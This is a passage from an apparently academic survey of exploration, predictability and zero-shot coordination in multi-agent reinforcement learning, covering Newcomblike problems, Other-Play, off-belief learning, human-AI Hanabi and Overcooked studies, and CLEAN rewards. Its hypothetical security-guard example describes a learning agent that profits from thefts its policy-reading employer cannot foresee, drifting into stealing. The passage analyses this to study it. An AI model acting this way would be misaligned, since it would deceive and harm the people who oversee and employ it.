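In their account, exploration corrects false beliefs about actions that the agent would otherwise avoid, such as trying a new route in the shopper example. But this works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones.

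In the interview example, an agent that explores in this way applies to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even with no risk of being caught. A rare exploratory theft may be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly deserves punishment. If the agent stole regularly, it would lose the job. The agent therefore learns from exploration what happens when it steals unexpectedly, which differs from what happens when the interviewer can predict that it will steal.

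Some invented numbers show how this plays out. The guard earns 10 per shift, and a theft brings it another 50. The employer gains 2 from an honest shift and loses 98 from a shift with a theft. Before each shift, the employer reads the guard's current policy but can't see the random draws. If the policy steals with probability p, the employer expects to gain

$$2(1-p)-98p=2-100p$$

and so hires the guard only if p is below 2 per cent.

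At ε = 0.02, a guard whose greedy action is to work honestly steals on 1 per cent of shifts, and the employer hires it. Suppose the guard's estimate is 10 for honest work and starts at 0 for stealing, with a learning rate of 0.1. An exploratory theft earns 60 in total, so the first raises the estimate for stealing to 6 and the second to 11.4. After about 200 shifts, stealing becomes the greedy action, and the guard's chance of stealing rises to 99 per cent. The employer reads the new policy and stops hiring the guard. Without a job, the guard gets no experience that could correct its estimates.

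The guard hasn't made an error of arithmetic. Stealing really does earn 60 as long as the employer expects honesty. But the guard credits the whole 60 to the action, when most of it depended on having a policy that hardly ever steals. (The designer could record a reward of 0 against stealing for each shift the guard misses. The estimate would then fall below 10 after two missed shifts, and the employer would hire the guard again, until its next exploratory theft.)

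If a theft cost the employer 998 instead of 98, it would hire only guards with p below 0.2 per cent. It would reject the guard at ε = 0.02, whose greedy action is honest, because exploration alone makes p too high. The guard would need ε below 0.004 to be hired.

Most employers can't read a policy exactly. Suppose this employer tests the guard in 20 simulated shifts, where it behaves just as it would at work, and hires it only if it never steals. The chance of passing is (1 − p)²⁰. The table shows what happens to a guard whose greedy action is honest.

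| ε | Probability of theft per shift | Chance of being hired | Average income per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 1% | 82% | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 36% | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 12% | 1.8 |

With this test, any exploration reduces the guard's average income, including anything stolen. The employer who reads the policy and applies a fixed limit gives the guard a worse incentive, because the guard would earn the most, almost 11 per shift, by stealing just under 2 per cent of the time.

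### Which policies learners can settle on

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues gave a general analysis of what happens to learners in such situations. Their everyday example is a self-driving car that tries careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both, and careful driving looks best. Once cars of this type are common, other drivers learn that they are careful and start cutting them off. The trial couldn't measure this effect of being known as a careful driver.

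Their model, the Newcomblike decision process, extends an ordinary decision problem by letting rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. Other agents may respond to the policy in any way, sensible or not. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one with a sure prize. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

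In their version, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to p, the probability that the agent's policy takes one box, and the transparent box contains 5. Given the policy, the expected rewards are

$$q(\text{one box})=10p,\qquad q(\text{both boxes})=10p+5$$

Taking both boxes is better by 5 at every value of p. But the policy as a whole earns

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. An agent that takes one box 95 per cent of the time sees average rewards of 9.5 for one box and 14.5 for both, so it learns to take both. After it has switched, its income falls from 9.75 to 5.25. Its estimates still favour taking both boxes, now by 5.5 to 0.5.

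Bell and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a broad class of learners. Suppose that an agent's estimates become accurate if its policy settles down, and that it acts greedily in the limit. If its policy converges at all, it must converge to a ratifiable one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\ \Rightarrow\ a\in\arg\max_{a'} q_\pi(s,a')$$

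Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the condition on estimates when the environment responds smoothly to the policy, the learning rates are suitable, and the agent tries every action infinitely often. The table compares the best and the ratifiable policies in four problems. In two of them, the agent plays a game with a partner that has the same policy. In these games, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms an equilibrium with itself. In the coordination game, the reward is 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise.

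| Problem | Best policy | Average reward | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take one box | 10 | Always take both (5) |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Always cooperate | 3 | Always defect (1) |
| Coordination game against a copy | Always choose a | 2 | Always a (2), always b (1), or a one time in three (0.67) |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time | 5 | The same |

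In Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities, and Death waits in the one that the agent's policy makes more likely. In the smooth version studied here, Death instead picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if not, so the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability 1/2.

The theorem depends on exploration. If an agent stops trying some actions, its estimates for them may stay wrong, and Bell and colleagues can then prove only the weaker condition that all the actions it does take must be equally good. Every deterministic policy meets that condition, including always taking one box. Similarly, a guard that never tries stealing can stay honest and employed because it never learns what a theft would earn. But designers can't rely on this in general, because an agent that stops exploring may equally well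 get stuck with a bad policy.

The damage also depends on what the partner can foresee. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's action with some fixed accuracy, including any random draw. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary decision problem, in which standard methods work. If an employer could foresee each theft by a guard and stayed away on those shifts, the guard would never find that stealing pays. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an early test of SARSA at ε = 0.1 on Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma, found that the agent learned the action with the highest expected reward, and concluded that how designers set up the rewards matters most.

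Some learners never settle on a policy. An epsilon-greedy agent can't converge in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability and the agent always favours one. A softmax agent can mix its actions evenly. In a variant where the best policy is to go to one city two thirds of the time, softmax agents converged reliably if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even slowly cooling softmax agents almost surely fail to converge.

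A more natural case is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In simulations, epsilon-greedy agents kept switching from one favourite action to another, and each phase lasted longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither type of agent ever converges in this game, but they have no proof. The lengthening phases can mislead an observer, because an agent that has favoured one action for a long time may still switch to another.

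### Exploring over whole policies

The guard went wrong because it valued individual actions. It could instead value whole policies by following an honest one for a while, then a dishonest one, and comparing their average incomes. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider. In Newcomb's problem, this kind of learner would find that always taking both boxes earns 5, an even mixture of the two choices earns 7.5, and always taking one box earns 10.

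This works only if the partner responds to the policy being tried and the trial lasts long enough for it to do so. Suppose the guard switches to stealing on every shift and the employer needs ten shifts to find out. The guard collects 600 over those ten shifts and nothing afterward. Over a trial of 50 shifts, that averages 12 per shift, more than the 10 it earns by honest work. The honest policy earns more only if trials last more than 60 shifts, and by then the employer has suffered ten thefts.

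An employer who can see which policy the guard is using would refuse to hire the guard for even the first dishonest shift, so the guard would learn quickly and without stealing anything. But random exploration over policies is still noise to a partner who doesn't know which policy is being tried. If the employer knows only that the guard tries the dishonest policy in one random week out of 20, it faces an average theft rate of 5 per cent and won't hire the guard in any week. The guard then earns nothing from either policy and learns nothing about how they differ.

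The number of possible policies also grows exponentially with the number of situations. One way to handle this is to train a network to predict a policy's income from its description, so that experience with one policy informs the estimates for others. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but leave open how practical it is.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares whole policies by their expected reward in the worst case it considers possible. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one. Their predictor has an accuracy α and forecasts one box with probability

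$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$$

For each extra unit of p, the agent gains 10(2α − 1) from the opaque box and loses 1 from the transparent one, so taking one box is best when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. There was also no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to act on, so an ordinary planner comparing whole policies would probably have made the same choice. The experiment shows that an agent with a correct model of how its partner responds can choose a trustworthy policy without trying any others. An agent without such a model has to acquire one, and if it learns by trial and error, some of its errors will harm the partner.

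## What stays unpredictable after exploration stops

An agent that has stopped exploring can still be unpredictable to a partner meeting it for the first time. If the agent follows a convention it picked up by chance during training, the partner can't work out what it will do from the task alone. An employer who has watched an honest guard for months can predict it well once it stops exploring, because the employer has a record of its behavior.

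### How chance becomes a convention

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. They score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two Q-learners start with an estimate of 0 for every lever and pull at random until they get a reward. The first time they match, say on lever 3, both raise their estimate for it, and it becomes the greedy action for both. Once exploration stops, they pull lever 3 every time and always score 1. A second pair is equally likely to settle on any of the ten levers, so a player from the first pair matches a player from the second with probability 1/10. If they don't match on the first round, they never will, because neither is still learning.

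Each of these agents has an entropy rate of zero, but a newcomer's uncertainty about an agent's first pull is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. An observer who knew the policy of the exploring agent with five actions faced only 0.56 bits of uncertainty per step.

One observation is enough to learn which lever an agent pulls, but richer games have many conventions. Suppose two Hanabi agents each use the five colour hints to tell a partner which of its five cards to play. There are 120 ways to match colours to cards. Two agents that learned separately will agree on one colour out of five on average, and more than a third of the time they will agree on none.

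Researchers measure this by comparing self-play scores with scores from cross-play, in which agents play with partners from separate training runs. If J is the average score and π₁ and π₂ are two separately trained pairs, the cross-play score is

$$XP(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_1^1,\pi_2^2)+J(\pi_2^1,\pi_1^2)\big]$$

where the upper number is the player's seat.

Bard and colleagues reported in 2019 that Hanabi agents trained in separate runs scored only slightly above zero when paired. Hu and colleagues then trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), using four network designs with three random seeds each. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. SAD agents don't explore at deployment, so exploration noise can't explain the drop. In one pairing, an agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard the first card in the partner's hand,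 but the partner took the hint as a request to play the second.

The size of the gap depends on what differs between the runs. A published self-play agent from the earlier SAD work averaged 20.99 when paired with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

### Other-Play

Other-Play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. It uses a task's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping red and blue everywhere is a symmetry, but swapping the 1s and 2s isn't, because players have to play the cards in order.

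Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score. Other-Play looks for policies that still score well when one partner's labels have been shuffled:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

Here Φ is the set of symmetries and φ is one drawn at random. In each training episode, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled copy of the game. If one agent uses "red" to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see the hint as "blue" in one game and "green" in the next, so the agents never benefit from the convention.

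In a second lever game, nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play agents choose one of the nine and score 1.0 in training, but with a separately trained partner they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-Play shuffles the nine identical levers during training, so choosing one of them averages 0.11 there too. The agents therefore learn to choose the 0.9 lever, which a new partner can work out from the payoffs. They score 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

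Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours in Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points and hardly changed self-play scores. But card prediction alone raised cross-play scores slightly more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal.

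Other-Play also leaves some conventions in place. One agent treated a hint of any colour as a signal to play the fifth card. This convention is the same for every colour, so shuffling the colours doesn't affect it, but a partner with a different convention will still misread the hint. Forkel and colleagues note that several incompatible policies can all be optimal under Other-Play, even when the designer knows every symmetry.

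Other-Play assumes that the designer can list the symmetries in advance and that the partner's designer has used it too. It also assumes that the partners share no meaningful labels. Two robots that both know which side of a doorway is north could agree on "north goes first", and people often coordinate through such shared labels.

Independent designers would also write their own code, whereas most studies of cross-play change only the random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters. They trained 176 Other-Play agents on Yokai, a newer benchmark for coordination with unfamiliar partners. The agents came from 22 variants of the same algorithm, which differed in details such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. After the researchers discarded the 11 variants that did poorly in self-play, the remaining agents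 averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from a different one. Changing the seed therefore seems a reasonable substitute for independent code, at least for this method in this game.

### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning instead addresses conventions by controlling how agents interpret one another's past actions. In self-play, an agent interprets a partner's hint by assuming that the partner follows the policy the two are learning together. The hint's meaning and the policy depend on each other, so many combinations are self-consistent, and which one the agents learn depends on chance.

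Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this circle with two policies. An agent interprets all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts uniformly at random. It assumes that all future actions will come from the policy it is learning, π₁. The value of an action is then

$$Q^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(a\mid\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\big[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]$$

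Here τⁱ is what the agent has seen and done so far, and B is the belief it would hold about the full history τ, including the hidden facts, if everyone had followed π₀. R is the immediate reward, and V is the expected reward from the next history τ′ onwards. If π₀ is random, this belief matches an observer's belief at ε = 1, when the choice of action gives no information about what the actor knows. A player who gets the hint "red" still learns that the card is red, but learns nothing about why the partner gave the hint.

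A version of the earlier cat-and-dog game shows the effect. Bob's guess still wins or loses 10 points and Alice can still end the game to score 1, but showing Bob the animal now subtracts only 5. Alice can also switch a light on or leave it off, and Bob can decline to guess and score 0.5. In self-play, pairs learned to use the light as a code and scored 10. Half of the pairs used one code and half used the opposite one, so agents from separate runs scored 10 in about half of their pairings and −10 in the rest.

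With off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. Guessing scores 0 on average, so he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. Alice can therefore get 0.5 by signalling, 1 by ending the game or 5 by showing Bob the animal. She shows it, and the pair scores 5 whichever runs the two agents come from.

This works because of the split between past and future. If Alice also expected Bob's future guess to be random, showing him the animal would be pointless, so she would end the game. Agents trained as a best response to a fully random partner did end the game.

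Hu and colleagues prove that each starting policy π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ if the agent chooses by softmax at a fixed temperature. At the last step of the game, π₀ determines the agent's belief, which determines the value of each action and therefore its probability. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step in turn, back to the start.

The resulting agent uses no conventions, which limits its score. Designers can reintroduce some conventions in a controlled way by repeating the procedure with π₁ as the new starting policy. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from a level 1 agent, so it can infer that a partner who avoids an apparently good action probably knows something. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained the colour-hinting agent to tell its partner what to play mainly through colours, and the imitation agent to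 copy how people played in games with each other.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With colour-hinting agent | With imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

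Agents that play without conventions score about 3 points lower in self-play, and three more levels of off-belief learning recover nearly all of that loss. The Other-Play agents had all learned to signal playable cards by hinting ranks, so they did well together but poorly with the colour-hinting agent. The off-belief agents did much better than the Other-Play agents when paired with partners trained by other methods.

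Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, but designers have to agree on the starting policy and, ideally, on the number of levels. The proof also covers only turn-based games. If both players act at once, as with the levers, the method reduces to self-play. Designers can avoid this by having the players move one after the other and hiding the first move from the second player.

Suppose robot A counts as first at the doorway. Robot B assumes that A goes half the time, so for B, going is worth 1 − 6 × 0.5 = −2 and waiting is worth 0.5. B therefore waits, and A can predict this and goes. The pair scores a perfect 1, but only if both designers have decided that A counts as first, which is itself a convention.

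### More randomness in training, more agreement afterwards

Separately trained agents can also become compatible if they act more randomly during training. Suppose an agent and its partner each pull one of two levers and receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. By chance, the partner has come to pull the left lever 60 per cent of the time, so the agent's expected reward is 0.6 for the left lever and 0.4 for the right. With an entropy bonus of α = 0.3, the agent's best policy is to pull the left lever 66 per cent of the time. This gives the partner a reason to pull left more often, and the preference grows into a convention. With α = 1, the agent's best policy is to pull left only 55 per cent of the time, so the preference fades.

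A large enough bonus therefore removes preferences that come only from chance, but agents can still learn preferences that the task supports. Forkel and colleagues prove that above some level of the bonus, learning leads to the same policy from every starting point. The proof assumes exact learning updates and a separate set of action probabilities for every possible history, but the effect also appeared in neural networks. The table shows cross-play scores alongside the self-play scores of their Hanabi agents, which played greedily after training. The small bonus was 0.01 and the large one was 0.05 (0.08 with five players).

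| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The agents trained with the small bonus are as skilled as any in self-play, but teams of four or five from different runs score almost nothing. With the large bonus, the two-player cross-play score exceeded the previous record of 24.30, set by a method derived from off-belief learning. Training also took less time. One two-player run took more than 40 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning.

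Partners don't need exactly the same bonus. Agents trained with different bonuses were almost fully compatible when the bonuses were high and close together. But in Yokai, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could hardly learn anything. A large bonus can also rule out policies that need a reliable partner, as it did in the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal carried a penalty of 8.

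### Tests with people

People bring their own conventions, which no training run has had to match. Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way.

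Sixty people were recruited online, and each was assigned to one of three kinds of agent. One had trained with itself, one had trained in a population of other agents, and one had trained with a model that imitated recorded human play. Everyone played the same five kitchens, and performance was measured by average reward over 400 time steps. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It did clearly better in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

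Some of the failures came from fixed habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents trained without a human model usually acted as if their partner would move in one particular direction for a given part of the task. They kept colliding with people who went the other way until the person gave in. In a cramped kitchen, these agents always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone stood in the way. People learned to predict the route, but they still had to do all the adapting by moving aside.

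Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each agent's policy predicted what people did. The policies of the two agents that had trained without a human model predicted poorly, and the human model did much better. This measures how well the agent's policy predicts the person, not how well the person can predict the agent.

The human model also acted more randomly than a self-trained agent, so training with it may simply have exposed its partner to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues don't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely to explain the result, because the agents trained in a population should have had the same advantage and did no better.

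In a test reported in Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper, 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts each played once with an Other-Play agent and once with a self-play agent. They played in random order and were told nothing about either agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. Teams kept their points if they lost their last life, and averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent averaged 20.99 with partners from other seeds, so doing well with near-copies didn't guarantee doing well with people.

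People don't necessarily like a teammate that scores well. In a 2021 study by Siu and others, people preferred SmartBot, a rule-based Hanabi program, to a learned Other-Play agent. SmartBot uses common human conventions, so familiarity could explain much of this preference. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also reported that people regarded rule-based agents as better teammates, although learned agents had slightly overtaken them in performance.

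*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without being told which agents they were. After each set, they rated statements such as "The bot is predictable" and "I understand the bot's intentions" on a seven-point scale. The researchers added six of these ratings together to get an overall teamwork rating.

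The off-belief agents were among the highest rated, so people can prefer a learned teammate to a rule-based one. SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings. Other-Play had the best average score with the other agents in the pool, but an agent's average score with the others didn't significantly predict how people rated it. The score that people and agents achieved together correlated only weakly with the rating (0.20, excluding an agent that moved at random).

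People reacted strongly to moves that looked irrational. Across agents, a one-percentage-point increase in how often the agent discarded a card already known to be playable was associated with a drop in the teamwork rating of about a quarter of the scale. Participants could also press a button to mark a move as questionable. Of the card plays they marked, 43 per cent used a card already known to be unplayable, and a single exploratory move could easily look like that kind of mistake.

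Excluding the random agent, agents with higher action entropy tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.30), but this doesn't establish that people prefer unpredictable teammates. Action entropy here measures how evenly an agent uses its different actions over all its games, while predictability depends on the entropy of its next action given the situation. An agent that plays, discards and hints by a strict rule can have high overall entropy and still be perfectly predictable to someone who knows the rule. The correlation also rests on only seven agents, which differed in many other ways.

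### Separating predictability from skill and familiarity

None of these experiments isolates predictability. Carroll and colleagues compared scores, which depend on all of an agent's strengths and weaknesses. Siu and colleagues asked people directly about predictability, but their main analysis adds the answers to ratings of trust, understanding and expected performance. People may also call a bot predictable because it plays well, or because it plays as they do. In a stricter test, researchers would stop the game at intervals, ask people to predict the agent's next move, and compare agents of equal skill.

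Another option is to keep the agent the same and change only what the person knows about it. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked that displays the agent's predicted next moves as a trail of arrows in the kitchen. If people score higher with the arrows than without them, the agent's skill can't be the reason.

In one of the three experiments in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Because everyone played with all three kinds of partner, differences between participants matter less than in Carroll's design. The learned agent had trained by playing with the rule-based one, so it had probably adapted to many of the same conventions. This makes the comparison fairer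 but less informative about conventions that arise in self-play. The study's purpose was to develop questionnaires about perceived cooperation, which again record impressions rather than forecasts.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) prepared an agent for many conventions instead of trying to remove them. Twenty-five people tried four agents in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, and only this one led to a higher average score than people achieved with an expert human partner. In 2,349 of the 5,000 situations the agent encountered with people, there was a more than 50 per cent chance that they were using a particular one of its training conventions. People therefore often followed a recognisable convention, but in just over half of the situations no single convention was that likely.

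Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built simulated human Hanabi players from a large set of recorded games. Researchers can submit an agent and measure how well it scores with these players, but can't ask them, as they could ask people, whether the agent was predictable.

### Randomness that stays after training

Some agents still act randomly after training because their designers let them sample from their learned action probabilities instead of acting greedily. In Hanabi and Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that agents trained with a large bonus scored much higher when they acted greedily than when they sampled. Sampling affects a partner the same way exploration noise does, even if the agent no longer learns from it.

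Sampling can help when partners are identical, though. Suppose two copies of the same robot meet at the doorway and nothing tells them apart. If they are deterministic, both go and score −5, or both wait and score 0. If each goes with probability p, the average score is

$$2p(1-p)-5p^2=2p-7p^2$$

The pair's average reward is highest, at 0.14 per attempt, when each robot goes with probability p = 1/7. Exactly one robot then goes in 24 per cent of attempts, and they collide in 2 per cent. The pair would earn 1 on every attempt if they shared a convention, but without one they earn more with some randomness than with none.

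An agent may also keep learning after deployment, which lets it adapt to its partner but makes the partner's knowledge of it less reliable. The people in the cramped kitchen learned to step aside because the agent's route never changed. If an update had switched the route, their habit could have put them in the way. Hu and colleagues list adapting within a game as something people do and off-belief agents don't.

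Sampling is a common source of randomness in language-model agents. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores each possible token and usually samples the next one with the same softmax rule that some learning agents use to explore, at a temperature the operator sets. This sampling isn't exploration in the strict sense, because the agent doesn't do it to gather information, but a partner still has to forecast the results.

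Suppose ten copies of a model each choose between two options with a single token, and at temperature 1 each picks the first option 90 per cent of the time.

| Temperature | One copy picks the first option | All ten pick it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 65% |
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 13% |

A lower temperature helps if the copies need to agree and hurts if they need to spread out. Real agents are harder to analyse, because many write out their reasoning before they choose. A different word early in that reasoning can lead to a different decision, so a partner can't predict from the temperature alone how random the final action will be.

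Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, studied groups of ten identical agents running Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, at a temperature of 0.7. The agents played six kinds of game for 20 rounds each, over 1,080 episodes. They couldn't exchange messages, but the researchers varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could see.

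In all six games, the past actions of the agents that an agent observed helped predict how it changed its own. Agents tended to imitate one another in five games and to avoid one another's choices in the sixth, which rewarded spreading out. More observation tended to help, or made little difference, when individual and group interests were broadly aligned, but it tended to reduce the group's total reward when agents could gain at the others' expense. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups did best when agents saw none of the others' individual actions.

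Seeing more of what partners have done can therefore make a group worse off, as when agents copy free-riders. But the experiment measured actions and rewards, not how accurately the agents could forecast one another, and the temperature stayed at 0.7 throughout. To test whether temperature affects coordination, researchers would need to vary only the temperature and ask each agent for a forecast before every round. They would also need to include games that reward agents for choosing differently, because a temperature of zero could leave identical agents all making the same choice.

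## Exploring in private, on a schedule or by a shared plan

An agent that is still learning has to explore, but its exploration doesn't always have to look like noise to its partners. The agent can calculate privately what other actions would have earned. It can explore at a rate its partners know, or change its policy only at set times. Or the whole team can explore by following the same random plan.

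### Private exploration

Agents normally find out what an alternative action earns by taking it. HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer (2013), in *CLEAN Rewards for Improving Multiagent Coordination in the Presence of Exploration*, proposed rewards that let agents calculate this instead. CLEAN stands for Coordinated Learning without Exploratory Action Noise. In a task where each agent makes one choice per round, the method works like this:

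1. Every agent takes its greedy action. Together these form the joint action a, which earns the team G(a).
2. Each agent i privately picks an alternative action c_i, for example by epsilon-greedy.
3. It calculates what the team would have earned if it had taken c_i and its teammates had acted as they did.
4. It uses the difference as its reward for c_i.

In symbols, with a_i for the agent's greedy action, this reward is

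$$C_i = G(a-a_i+c_i)-G(a)$$

The agent then moves its estimate for c_i towards C_i, as in ordinary Q-learning. A positive C_i means the team would have done better with the alternative.

With private exploration, no agent ever carries out an exploratory action, so a partner who knows everyone's greedy actions can forecast each round correctly until one of those actions changes. A single deviation also proves that the policy has changed, whereas in the earlier example with five actions and ε = 0.1, an observer who saw one deviation was only 4 per cent sure of this.

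The main test was a congestion problem, the Gaussian squeeze domain. Each agent chooses how much to contribute to a total x, and the team earns

$$G = x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The reward rises with the total up to a point and then falls towards zero. Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015), in *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, used a version with 1,000 agents, μ = 200 and σ = 400. With these values, the best total is 400, which gives a reward of about 312.

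Suppose each agent can contribute any whole number from 0 to 9, and all of them explore openly at ε = 0.1. On average, 100 agents choose at random in each round and contribute 4.5 each, so exploration alone adds 450 to the total. The best greedy action for everyone is therefore 0. The team then receives a reward of about 300 per round, which is close to the maximum. But if exploration stops, the total and the reward both fall to 0.

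Colby and colleagues observed this kind of dependence when they trained agents for 1,000 rounds at ε = 0.1, froze their policies, and then replaced some of the agents with random ones. The team performed best when about 10 per cent of its agents were random, and worse when none were. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues argue in *CLEANing the Reward* (2014) that gradually reducing exploration doesn't fully solve the problem.

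They compared CLEAN rewards with the plain shared reward and with difference rewards. A difference reward is what the team earned minus what it would have earned if agent i had taken a default action. The subtraction removes much of the noise from teammates, but their exploratory actions still affect both terms. With 1,000 agents and μ = σ = 175, the CLEAN learners came close to the best possible performance and scored five times as much as the second-best learners, which used difference rewards.

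### What one agent can discover alone

The climbing game shows what private exploration can and can't find. Suppose both agents have settled on the safe action c, which earns 5. The table gives C_i for every alternative.

| Greedy actions | Reward | Agent 1's alternatives | Agent 2's alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, c) | 5 | a: −5, b: +1 | a: −5, b: −5 | Agent 1 switches to b |
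| (b, c) | 6 | a: −6, c: −1 | a: −36, b: +1 | Agent 2 switches to b |
| (b, b) | 7 | a: −37, c: −7 | a: −37, c: −1 | Neither switches |

Ordinary learners at ε = 0.1 got stuck at 6, because occasional payoffs of −30 outweighed the one point that agent 2 would gain by switching. CLEAN learners don't receive those payoffs, so they reach 7 no matter how much they explore in private.

They then stop. To earn 11, both agents have to switch to *a* in the same round. Each agent calculates the payoff for *a* assuming that its teammate stays on *b*, so it gets −30, and more private exploration only repeats this result.

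If neither agent starts on a, they always end at 7. If exactly one does, they reach 11 only if the other agent switches first. Suppose all nine starting points are equally likely, one agent at a time switches to its best alternative, and chance decides who goes first when both would gain. The pair then reaches 11 a third of the time.

Assuming that nobody else reacts also causes problems when a partner responds to the agent's policy. In the security-guard example, a guard that explored privately would never steal as an experiment, but it would calculate that stealing earns 50 more while it still has the job, adopt stealing as its greedy action, and then lose the job.

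The calculation is also harder in tasks with many steps. A different hint early in Hanabi would change what the other players do for the rest of the game, so the agent would need a model of their policies in addition to the scoring rules. This difficulty doesn't arise in the congestion problem because each round consists of a single choice.

### When many agents switch at once

Private exploration can also lead several agents to make the same change at the same time. Suppose both robots at the doorway are waiting, which earns each of them 0. Each calculates that going would have earned 1. If both act on this, they collide and score −5 each. Each then calculates that waiting would have earned 1, which is 6 more, and both go back to waiting. If only one robot had switched, the other would have calculated a loss of 6 from going and kept waiting.

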